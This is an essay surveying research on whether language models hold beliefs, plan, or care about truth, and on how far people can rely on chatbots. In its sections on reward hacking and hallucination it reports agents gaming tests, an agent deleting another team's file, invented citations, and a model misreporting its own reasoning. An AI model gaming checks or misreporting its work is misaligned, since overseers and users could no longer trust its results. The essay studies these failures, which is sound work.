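In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* described a classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then found that such classifiers failed on negated versions of the same statements, apparently because they had learned something that merely accompanied truth in the originals. In 2024 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported directions in models' activations that separated true statements from false ones even on new topics and in new sentence structures. Lennart Bürger and colleagues traced the failures on negated statements to a second direction, whose link to truth reverses when a sentence contains "not".

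*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examined every layer of four small models rather than just one. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4–10 it got negated sentences almost exactly backwards, with an AUC near 0. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. The early layers seem to represent whether the city and the country belong together, while "not" seems to be taken into account later. Bürger and colleagues had examined layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong, so their results may reflect a point partway through this process.

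The signal did not extend to harder statements. One task was to judge whether exactly two cities in a list of five were in Germany. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57, while one trained on the task itself scored 0.82. Probes could therefore detect truth in the longer lists, but not along the same direction. On sums with three operations, even probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65.

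Poulis and colleagues found that putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one they found without the question. Telling the model to assess statements also helped directions transfer between some tasks. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic did poorly on facts when the model only read the statements, but scored 0.96 when the model was told to assess them. So at least part of what these probes detect may be a judgment the model makes when asked, rather than a standing opinion.

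Rewording the questions can be just as disruptive. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes an "honesty direction" in models that researchers had trained on wrong answers. Its AUC was at least 0.9997 on the original questions but fell to 0.52–0.59 on paraphrases, even when only individual words changed. A near-perfect score on one set of questions is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents something as general as honesty.

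Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that the usual probes rest on three mistaken assumptions. The first is that a model treats every statement as either true or false. The second is that researchers' labels match what the model has learned. A researcher can use a map to label "Bissau is in Congo" as false, but the model may never have learned anything about Bissau. The third is that the signal for truth is at the last token. When they applied standard probes to earlier tokens, they got confident classifications for words like "the" and "city", before the sentence had claimed anything.

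Their own probe reads every token and sorts statements into true, false and neither. For the third group they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Across 16 models and three subjects (cities, medicines and word meanings), the new probe separated the three groups better than the older ones, which often confidently classed the invented statements as true or false. It also transferred better to new subjects. The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, so a model's internal state when it processes a falsehood is not just the absence of the signal for truth.

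The third signal could reflect missing knowledge, but it could also be a reaction to strange words. "Staakess" looks odd whatever the sentence claims about it. A better test would use real but obscure towns, including some the model had learned about and some it hadn't. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that using invented names to represent missing knowledge needs further validation.

These results give some support to the representationalist view. For simple facts, many models have an internal state that depends on whether a statement is true and, from the middle layers on, takes negation into account. A sceptic can answer that the true statements in these test sets are also the ones most texts agree with, so a direction that represents "this agrees with what people write" would score equally well. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test statements that people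 often repeat but that the model has good evidence against.

### Information that the answer does not use

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared what probes could read in six models with what the models answered, before and after post-training. One test used negated statements about cities and countries. The score was *d′*, a measure from psychology. A value of 0 means guessing, a negative value means the order is reversed, and the maximum here was 4.54.

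| Model | Probe before post-training | Answers before | Answers after fine-tuning on example dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 |
| Apertus | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |

Before post-training, both models answered "False" to almost everything. Two others, Qwen3 and OLMo 3, already judged every statement correctly.

Laubrock concludes that the truth was available inside OLMo 2 and Apertus all along and that training taught the models to use it. The perfect probe scores don't quite establish this. Every statement in the set contains "not", so it is true exactly when the city and the country do not match. A probe trained on such a set can learn to label a mismatch "true", even if the model has not worked out the negation. Other results in the paper support this reading, since a probe trained on statements without "not" got the negated ones backwards in both untrained models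 and ordered them correctly only after fine-tuning.

Patching also suggests that fine-tuning partly taught OLMo 2 to represent negated statements differently, while it mostly taught Apertus to make better use of the representations it already had. Laubrock copied activations from the fine-tuned version of each model into the earlier version. In OLMo 2, copying only the layer 12 activations at the statement itself produced 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, copying only the activations at the statement never produced more than 23%, and most of the improvement came from activations at the words after the statement, where the model prepares its answer.

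Another of Laubrock's tests is a clearer example of models failing to use information they contain. Probes could distinguish German texts written by people from those written by AI, as could simple word counts, but the models' own answers were poor and often reversed the two. Fine-tuning OLMo 2 on 2,000 correctly labelled news texts raised its score on newspaper articles from about zero to 2.18. The same training made its judgments of short chat messages worse than chance, because the features that identify AI-written news stories do not identify AI-written chat messages.

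A state that only a researcher's probe can read is not yet a belief of the model's, because it does not meet Goldstein and Levinstein's condition that a representation helps to cause behaviour. Similarly, a blood test can reveal that someone is short of iron whether or not that person believes it.

### Planning a rhyme

An intention should also shape the steps that lead to its goal. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked for something like this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The researchers had set out to show that the model wrote the line word by word and chose a rhyme only at the end.

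Instead they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit" and had the model write the line again, it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they added a feature for "green", the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Across 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" produced a line with that ending 70% of the time. For example, a line about moonlight led to "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like" earlier in the line, which sets up the comparison with a rabbit.

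These examples were chosen from the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and they say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. The interventions are still good evidence that this model sometimes settles on an ending before writing the words that lead to it.

Hanna and Ameisen define a model as planning a word if an internal state representing the word causes the model both to produce the word later and to produce a context that fits it. Representing "Austin" after reading only "The capital of Texas" is not enough, because the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was called. A better test is "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model needs "an" if it is going to produce "accountant". Among the five Qwen-3 models whose internal states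 they studied, only the largest, with 14 billion weights, reliably produced "an". Suppressing its "accountant" features made "an" less likely. Smaller models had similar features, and amplifying them made these models produce "an" more often. In couplets, however, even the large Qwen models rarely shaped a line to fit its ending.

Other results seem to conflict with that. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) steered 23 open models at the end of a couplet's first line and changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In one case "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also removed the first line and the final word and asked the model to complete the second line. It chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words made that rhyme more likely. They conclude that models with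 as few as a billion weights plan ahead.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in the largest Qwen, Llama and Gemma models they tested. But replacing those activations redirected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, where it worked up to 63% of the time. The other models relied on the last word of the first line when producing the rhyme. Changing the activation at that word, as Maar and colleagues often did, may therefore be more like changing what the model has read than changing a plan. Similarly, a person who keeps looking back at "wing" while writing the next line is following a constraint but may not have chosen "sing" yet.

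Claude's "rabbit" state has several features of an intention, because it represents an outcome, helps to bring it about and affects how it is reached. This is more than the slogan "just autocomplete" suggests. But the aim is to reach a word, and nothing in the experiment connects that aim to an intention to inform or amuse a reader. It is also unclear how committed the model is to "rabbit", since "habit" was active at the same time. A sceptic can therefore accept that Claude plans in this way and still deny that it has the intentions Grice described.

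### Knowing and not knowing

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it couldn't find a definite record of him. Without the chat format, the same model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". This difference fits their finding that the model's "can't answer" features are active by default in a chat. A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model answer.

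The researchers tested this by turning on the "known answer" features for Batkin, which made Claude name a sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing the same features for Jordan sometimes made it output words such as "Hypothetical". Contrary to their prediction, activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. Many of the interventions also had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity. The mechanism they describe is probably only part of the real one.

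The signal can also be wrong. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one on image recognition that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, it declined without any intervention. So the signal seems to respond to how familiar a person is, and Claude can recognise a name without having the particular fact it needs.

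Claude has a state that roughly tracks whether it can answer a question, and this state affects whether it does. This complicates the charge that chatbots don't distinguish knowing from guessing. A representationalist could call the state a crude estimate of the model's own knowledge. A sceptic could say that it registers only how much text the model has seen about someone, and that a model can filter questions this way without having any view about what it knows.

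Anthropic reports that when Claude was asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes gave an answer and described a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of that calculation in its activations. The company calls this bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense. The researchers' method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so it may have missed a real calculation. Claude can also misdescribe how it reached a correct answer. It added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit, but when asked how it had done this, it described the standard method of carrying the one.

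### Beliefs that shift with the context

Even a good probe has to learn from examples, so researchers must first decide which of a model's statements contradict its beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, argues that they often cannot do this with confidence. Honesty tests such as MASK, by Ren and colleagues, assume that a model keeps its belief when a prompt pressures it, but the prompt may have changed the belief.

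The researchers told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini then identified itself as Qwen and usually kept doing so under questioning, although it could be persuaded by strong evidence to drop the claim. When the instructions said "Pretend you are Qwen", the effect was different. The researchers infer that the plain instruction changed what Gemini believed about itself, so its false statement was an honest mistake. They doubt that training to obey such instructions explains the result, because the instruction to pretend was also an instruction but had a different effect.

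Role play causes the opposite problem, because the model may still hold its belief but be writing fiction. In one scenario from MASK, the model is a guard who has to tell the President whether secret documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave false assurances, but it also wrote "I snap to attention" and described the look on its face. Under MASK, this would count as a lie. Yet when researchers showed Gemini prompts from MASK and asked who would write them, it often named an AI safety researcher. When they told it after a scenario that it could stop role-playing, it nearly always went back to being Gemini. The researchers admit that their questions may themselves have made the model treat the scene as unreal.

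It may be hard to tell what a chatbot believes partly because its aims are also unknown. Someone who knows what an agent wants and sees what it does can often work out what it believes. With an animal, hunger and fear are reasonable guesses about what it wants. With a chatbot, both the beliefs and the aims are uncertain, and in an ordinary conversation its only actions are more statements. Agents that use tools should be easier to interpret, because their actions can contradict their statements.

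Smolin and Wilder found that capable models give consistent answers to many questions about the same case. This does not remove the difficulty, because their questions did not ask the models to play a role. A belief that is stable in one setting can still change when a prompt introduces another setting.

### What would count as a belief

These studies suggest what a representationalist should require before calling some state in a model the belief that Paris is the capital of France:

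1. The state carries information about whether Paris is the capital, and still does so when someone negates or rewords the sentence.
2. Changing the state changes the model's outputs about Paris and leaves unrelated ones alone.
3. The state differs from those the model is in when it has no information either way, and it can be stronger or weaker.
4. It combines with other states to guide inferences and actions, such as where an agent books a hotel for someone visiting the French capital.
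5. It gives way to evidence about France, but not to a mere change of role or phrasing.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested several of these requirements together. They stopped each model just before the last word of a statement, for instance after "The city of Riga is in", and pushed its activations along a truth direction. They compared the effect on the right word, "Latvia", with the effect on a random word of the same length. The effect on the right word was larger by 0.44 standard deviations with their own probe's direction and by 0.41 with Bürger and colleagues' direction, even though the latter was much worse at classifying statements on new subjects. A direction can therefore influence a model's answers without being a general signal for truth.

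Some internal states seem to depend less on wording than the "honesty direction" did. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude used many of the same features to produce the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in each language. But a concept is only part of a belief, since someone can have the concept of smallness without believing that anything in particular is small.

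The requirements about action and evidence are the hardest to test. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used single statements outside any conversation, and their models' only task was to continue the text. A convincing experiment would track one internal state while an agent reads conflicting reports, adopts a role, drops it, and then has to act.

Interpretationists hold that a belief does not require a separate internal state. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to let another attack. An opponent can use this habit to predict the program's moves, even though the program may find each attack through a fresh search and have no internal representation of "discovered attack". If some of a chatbot's beliefs are like that, probes could miss them however well they worked.

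## Records of chatbots in use and surveys of their users

Hicks, Humphries and Slater expected little from giving chatbots access to databases and search engines, because a chatbot that aims only to produce convincing text would use better sources only to sound more convincing. They also doubted that training in step-by-step reasoning would completely solve the problem. Their evidence came from the chatbots of 2023, and much more is now available.

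### Invented facts with and without search

Web search has made chatbots much more accurate on short factual questions. SimpleQA is a test of questions that each have a single undisputed answer. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking gets 95.1% of them right when it can search the web. About 3% of the test's reference answers are probably wrong, so there is little room left for improvement.

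Fan and colleagues therefore built a harder test, with 950 opening questions about law, medicine, academic research and coding. Another language model asks follow-up questions, and the chatbot has to cite a source for each factual claim. A judging program then finds and reads the source, except in coding, where sources are rare. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on about 60% of claims without search and about 30% with it. Reasoning before answering also reduced errors, though more reasoning did not always reduce them further.

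A claim fails if the cited source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. A true statement with the wrong citation counts as a failure, so 30% is not the share of false claims. In one failure, a model cited the real paper that introduced SimpleQA but said that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

On both tests, search helped much more than the prediction implied. The remaining errors still fit the reasoning behind the prediction, since a model that cites a real paper but makes up its contents has used the paper to look reliable. But peer-reviewed articles also often misreport the works they cite, and few readers conclude that their authors are indifferent to truth. Step-by-step reasoning has also done better than Hicks, Humphries and Slater expected, at least in mathematics, where models now write proofs that a computer can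 check.

Chatbots still often invent sources when they answer without search. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked models to supply it. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Some responses gave a real title with the identifier of an unrelated paper. In one case, the title was of a heart study and the identifier belonged to a paper on orthodontics.

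Many of the other references were partly invented. When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the list of authors was right only 51.7% of the time. When the list was wrong, the first author was typically correct and the model had made up the rest. A user who recognised the title, journal and first author would have no warning that the other names were false.

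Models may contain information that could provide such a warning. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models gave inconsistent lists of authors for papers they had invented, but recalled real papers' authors accurately. Asking a model for a paper's authors several times could therefore expose many invented papers. Topaz and colleagues' results suggest that this check would also cast doubt on some real ones.

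### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and three colleagues, gives OpenAI's explanation in two parts, one about next-word training and one about what happens afterwards.

Some facts follow a pattern that a model can learn, such as the spelling of common words. Others, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern, so a model has little chance of reliably learning one that appears just once in its training text. Kalai and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that if 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model trained only to predict the next word will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This can happen even if the training text contains no errors.

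That explains why a model lacks some answers, but not why it gives one anyway. When the researchers asked an open model for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They blame the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these don't penalise wrong answers, so they encourage guessing, as exams marked this way do among students.

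OpenAI's results for two of its models on SimpleQA show how much the marking matters. The last column subtracts a point for each wrong answer:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score per 100 questions | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

Under the usual scoring, o4-mini does slightly better than GPT-5-thinking-mini, although it is wrong nearly three times as often. Deducting a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead. GPT-5-thinking-mini also chose reasonably well when to decline, since 46% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

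Declining to answer does not always work so well. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 invented references in the smallest share of its responses, 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the answers it did give were inventions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never declined, yet it invented references in only 13.0% of its responses. At least 84% of Sonnet's responses named a real paper, compared with about 38% of those from Opus. Opus would score higher than Sonnet only if an invented reference were penalized roughly 17 times as heavily as a real one was rewarded. A model can therefore decline often without being good at separating the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. Every model except Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined less than 3% of the time, as one would expect if their training had rewarded guessing.

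Someone who guesses in an exam may care a great deal about the truth outside it. Similarly, a chatbot's guessing is poor evidence that it lacks anything comparable to caring about the truth, though whether it has any such thing remains an open question.

### Invented citations in courts and journals

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about material invented by AI, mostly citations to cases that don't exist. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 decisions on 23 November 2026. New decisions fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by then. At that pace the fourth quarter would end with about 200, though courts and Charlotin may not yet have caught up with recent filings.

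Charlotin credits the fall largely to better models and tools. It doesn't seem to be due to lawyers giving up AI. Nadia Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, who are law students working at firms, had used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Lawyers may also be checking more carefully now that judges have punished some of them. But most of the cases involve people representing themselves.

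Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The count therefore leaves out a lot, including any invented citation that nobody noticed. AI answers to internet searches can also contain invented citations. According to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a senior British prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent that apparently came from such an answer.

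In biomedical journals, by contrast, invented references have become more common. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes an audit in which Topaz and colleagues checked about 2.5 million papers. They found an invented reference in about one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in early 2026. Models improved over those years, so the most likely explanation is that many more authors used them and few checked the results. Journal reviewers seldom look up every reference, while a lawyer in court has good reason to look up every case the other side cites.

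Records like these show how much harm invented sources do and where people fail to catch them. They are worse evidence about the models than a controlled test, because they depend on how many people use a model and how carefully they check its output, as well as on the model's accuracy.

### How often agents cheat

Agents can disregard the truth in their actions as well as in their answers. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score through a loophole instead of doing the task, for example by writing a program that recognises the tests and outputs the expected results. In December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety, published cheating rates for 20 models in its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The lowest was 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic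 Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

All of these systems are built on language models, so that alone doesn't determine how often an agent cheats. Differences in training are a natural explanation for the gaps, but the models may also differ in size and internal design, which companies often keep secret. Comparing models from one developer removes some of these differences. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1% (uncertainty range 1.2% to 7.8%), but the two versions may differ in more than training. The imaginary shop test in *Machine Bullshit* is better evidence that training matters, because researchers tested the same networks before and after training.

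The setting also affects how often AI agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any other agent's work. Of those who then saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no record of other agents' work, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

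Gray Swan's figures are therefore rates for particular scenarios. A model with a low rate when it works alone may have a much higher one in a team. This resembles the problem Goldstein and Levinstein raised about stable aims, since what an agent seems to want can change with what it has just read.

Cheating is also only a rough guide to disregard for truth. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. This was careless towards that team, but the agent need not have said anything false. Likewise, an agent that fakes a test result and tells the user so has cheated without misleading the user. If it instead reports that the program works, it has told the user something false. To fool a test, it may also need an accurate idea of how the test works, so it could be closer to Frankfurt's liar than to his bullshitter.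 A better measure would compare what agents did with what they later told the user.

### Aiming at truth and being selected for it

Suppose a future chatbot never cheated, never invented a source, and admitted ignorance exactly when it should. It might be trying to tell the truth, or training might have kept whatever internal processes produced correct answers without giving it any aim. Both explanations predict this record, and both predict that search will help and that penalties for wrong answers will reduce guessing.

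An interpretationist may accept that a chatbot wants to be right if treating it that way predicts its behaviour well in a wide enough range of cases. A representationalist would want to find an internal state that works as an aim, for instance one that makes the chatbot look for evidence in unfamiliar situations and resist easier ways to please the user. Neither can settle the question by counting past errors. Cases where telling the truth conflicts with getting the user's approval are more informative, though a chatbot could have learned to handle those from its training as well.

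### What people attribute to chatbots

Many people are willing to attribute some kind of mind to chatbots, but the share who do depends heavily on the question. In 2024 the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 US residents how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences, on a scale from 1 to 100. About 67% chose a number above 1. Someone who chose 5 may only have been unwilling to rule it out, so the result doesn't show that two-thirds of people think ChatGPT is conscious, as is sometimes claimed. The question was also only about experience, so someone could answer 1 and still think that ChatGPT understands what it reads.

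People also apply the word "lie" to machines. In *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021), the philosopher Markus Kneer reported that people attributed intentions to deceive to a robot, and called its deceptive statements lies as readily as a human's. The robot was imaginary, so the experiment doesn't measure how many users think ChatGPT lies to them. But it suggests that the ordinary concept of lying doesn't exclude machines. Philosophers who say a chatbot cannot lie therefore need to argue from its lack of beliefs or intentions rather than from how people use the word.

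Such answers are good evidence about people's concepts and expectations but much weaker evidence about chatbots, because people readily attribute minds to things. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) recall a classic experiment in which people watched triangles and circles moving on a screen and described a scene of pursuit, conflict and fear. The shapes had no minds, no matter how many viewers agreed on the story. Freire and colleagues suggest that language has a similar effect, and that even the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" encourages readers to imagine a speaker.

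Different people also attribute different mental states to the same machine. Freire and colleagues describe research on how people interpret scenes of humans interacting with robots. Among East Asian participants, those who believed more strongly in spirits or life in objects were more likely to attribute thought to the robots, but not emotion. Among Western participants, those with stronger beliefs of this kind were more likely to attribute emotion, but not thought.

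Cappelen and Dever think modern chatbots differ from ELIZA because the impression of talking to someone soon disappears with ELIZA but survives long conversations with a modern system. An interpretationist can count this real difference in behaviour as evidence. Freire and colleagues reply that a more convincing performance could simply make the illusion stronger. The interpretationist cares whether the attributions predict what the chatbot will do, and a survey that asks only for opinions doesn't test this.

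Surveys bear directly on Mallory's make-believe account because they could show how many users sincerely believe that a chatbot understands them. The 67% figure is too ambiguous to show this. A better survey would ask users whether they meant such descriptions literally, and would include people who had just used a chatbot for advice.

*LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Colombatto, Fleming and Birch on whether people who attribute more of a mind to a language model trust its advice more. The 410 participants rated the model's mental capacities, then made a series of decisions, which they could change after seeing its advice. Those who thought the model more intelligent, meaning better able to reason and plan, followed its advice more often. Those who attributed more feeling and experience to it followed its advice somewhat less. The researchers did not vary participants' opinions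 of the model, so the study cannot show that those opinions caused the trust. People who already found chatbots useful may have rated the model as more intelligent for that reason.

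## What the arguments imply for relying on chatbots

People who follow a chatbot's advice need a reason to believe it. Much of what we know comes from believing what other people say, which philosophers call accepting testimony. If a chatbot asserts nothing, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold, believing its output is not accepting testimony, and people need a different kind of reason to believe it.

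### Trusting a speaker and trusting an instrument

When a student tells a teacher that she is from Vermont, the teacher assumes that the student knows where she is from and is being sincere. Magnus (2025) uses this example in *On trusting chatbots* to explain why trust in a speaker doesn't carry over to chatbots. Knowledge and sincerity both involve beliefs, and Magnus thinks chatbots have none in the usual sense, though an interpretationist could reject that premise.

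Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, relies on a similar premise. A friend who lets you down betrays your trust, while a parachute that fails only disappoints your expectations. Pritchard argues that an informant deserves the trust we give to people only if they believe what they say. He borrows the example of a creationist who teaches evolution well because her job requires it. Her pupils can rely on what she tells them, but Pritchard thinks they would feel betrayed if they found out that she believes none of it. They still seem to learn about evolution from her, which suggests that this kind of trust matters less for knowledge than one might expect.

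*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a chatbot draws on the testimony of the people who wrote its training text but lacks the standing of someone who testifies, because nobody in the conversation takes responsibility for the claim. The paper also predicts that training will preserve general patterns better than details of who said what. Invented references fit this prediction, since models often give the right journal and year for a paper but the wrong authors.

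The alternative is to treat a chatbot as an instrument. Mallory uses the pocket calculator as a model and quotes the philosopher Ernest Sosa, who describes an instrument's readings as answers to questions and calls it reliable if it tends to answer correctly. On this view, someone can learn the capital of Burkina Faso from Apple's assistant Siri even if Siri means nothing by its answers, because they depend reliably on the facts, unlike those of a Ouija board.

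A listener needs some reason to think a speaker is competent and sincere, or at least no reason to doubt it, while someone using an instrument needs to know how accurate its readings are and in what conditions. A thermometer's maker can state its range and margin of error. Magnus points out that no single figure could describe a chatbot's accuracy, because it depends on the topic and the wording, and developers keep changing the model. A good score on short factual questions is little evidence that the same chatbot will describe a court judgment correctly.

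Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, accept the comparison with instruments but draw a stricter conclusion. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom asserting something means taking on a commitment to defend it and act on it. A two-year-old who says the house is on fire but doesn't grab a favourite toy and leave hasn't grasped what the words commit her to. Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines cannot assert anything because they cannot be responsible for anything. They conclude that a machine's output is worthless as evidence unless a person vouches for it.

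"Worthless" seems too strong. In another of Brandom's examples, a parrot reliably squawks "That is red!" in front of red things. The parrot is not making a claim, but anyone who knows its habits can infer that something red is nearby. Sparrow and Flenady can reply that whoever makes this inference takes responsibility for it. If so, a user can vouch for a chatbot based on its record, without waiting for an expert or a company to do so.

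### Is a reliable answer enough?

Philosophers disagree about whether a good track record is enough for knowledge. Reliabilists hold that a belief can count as knowledge if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Internalists also require the believer to have access to reasons for the belief. Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that chatbots increasingly meet the reliabilist standard but fail the internalist one.

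Pritchard thinks reliability isn't enough for knowledge, because a belief must also be *safe*, meaning that it could not easily have been false. Someone who concludes from the long odds alone that their lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but they don't know it, because a few balls could easily have fallen differently. They would know it if they read the result in a respected newspaper. A parachute that opens 99% of the time can also be unsafe, if a flaw makes it nearly fail at every jump. Pritchard argues that chatbots are like this parachute, because they can fabricate something at any time, in surprising places.

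This argument depends on how easily a chatbot could go wrong, whether or not it means or believes anything. Its weakness is that it treats a chatbot as a single source. A person's memory is safe for their own address but not for the address of a hotel they stayed in ten years ago. Likewise, a chatbot's answer about the capital of France may be safe even if its list of a little-known paper's authors is not.

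Users may find it hard to tell these cases apart. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) therefore argues that a system used in professional work should be accurate, signal when its reliability is limited, and let users inspect and challenge the basis of its answers. Pritchard agrees that people can gain knowledge with a chatbot's help if they check what it produces. Such a check helps only if it doesn't rely on a source with the same flaw as the chatbot.

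### A checked proof and unchecked advice

Landes (2025) argues in *Learning from AI's Bullshit* that people can learn even from bullshit if they check it. In his example, a bored gallery visitor tries to sound clever by saying that the village in Monet's *Haystacks* shows both stasis and change. His companion studies the painting and sees that this is true. When the visitor admits that he was bluffing, she can keep her belief because it no longer depends on his word. Landes concludes that people can learn from chatbots about anything within their "epistemic reach", meaning whatever they could find out for themselves with enough effort.

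Mathematics offers the clearest example. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. An exponent of 9/4 means that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers takes about *n*<sup>2.25</sup> arithmetic operations, and no method can do much better. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so anyone judging the answer by its plausibility might have rejected it. But Maier reports a version of the result in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules.

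Lean accepts or rejects a proof in the same way whether the model that wrote it wanted to find the truth, wanted to please its developers, or wanted nothing at all. If Lean itself works correctly, a formal statement whose proof it accepts is true. People still have to confirm that the definitions in the file match what mathematicians mean by matrix multiplication and its exponent, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of a slightly different statement. Reading the definitions is usually much less work than checking the whole proof. Hila (2026), in *The Twin LLM-Induced Problem*, worries that people can now use results of this kind without understanding them. That is a reason to want explanations as well as proofs, but not a reason to doubt the theorem.

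Now suppose that a tenant asks a chatbot how long she has to appeal against an eviction order. It answers 30 days, the real limit is 10, and she doesn't look it up. Magnus lists five ways in which people usually judge a source, and none of them helps her much:

- *Authority.* A chatbot has no professional standing, and Magnus argues that it could never be an authority because it models only what people write. The evidence about internal states makes that reason doubtful, but the tenant has no way to assess such evidence.
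- *Style.* Fluent legal prose is normally some evidence of legal training. A language model can produce it regardless of whether the content is right.
- *Plausibility.* Thirty days sounds reasonable. This test catches only absurd answers.
- *Calibration.* She could first ask about something she already knows. But Magnus found in 2023 that ChatGPT could explain a well-known argument in the philosophy of science quite well and then get a closely related thesis completely wrong.
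- *Sampling.* She could ask again, or ask another chatbot, but their mistakes may have the same cause.

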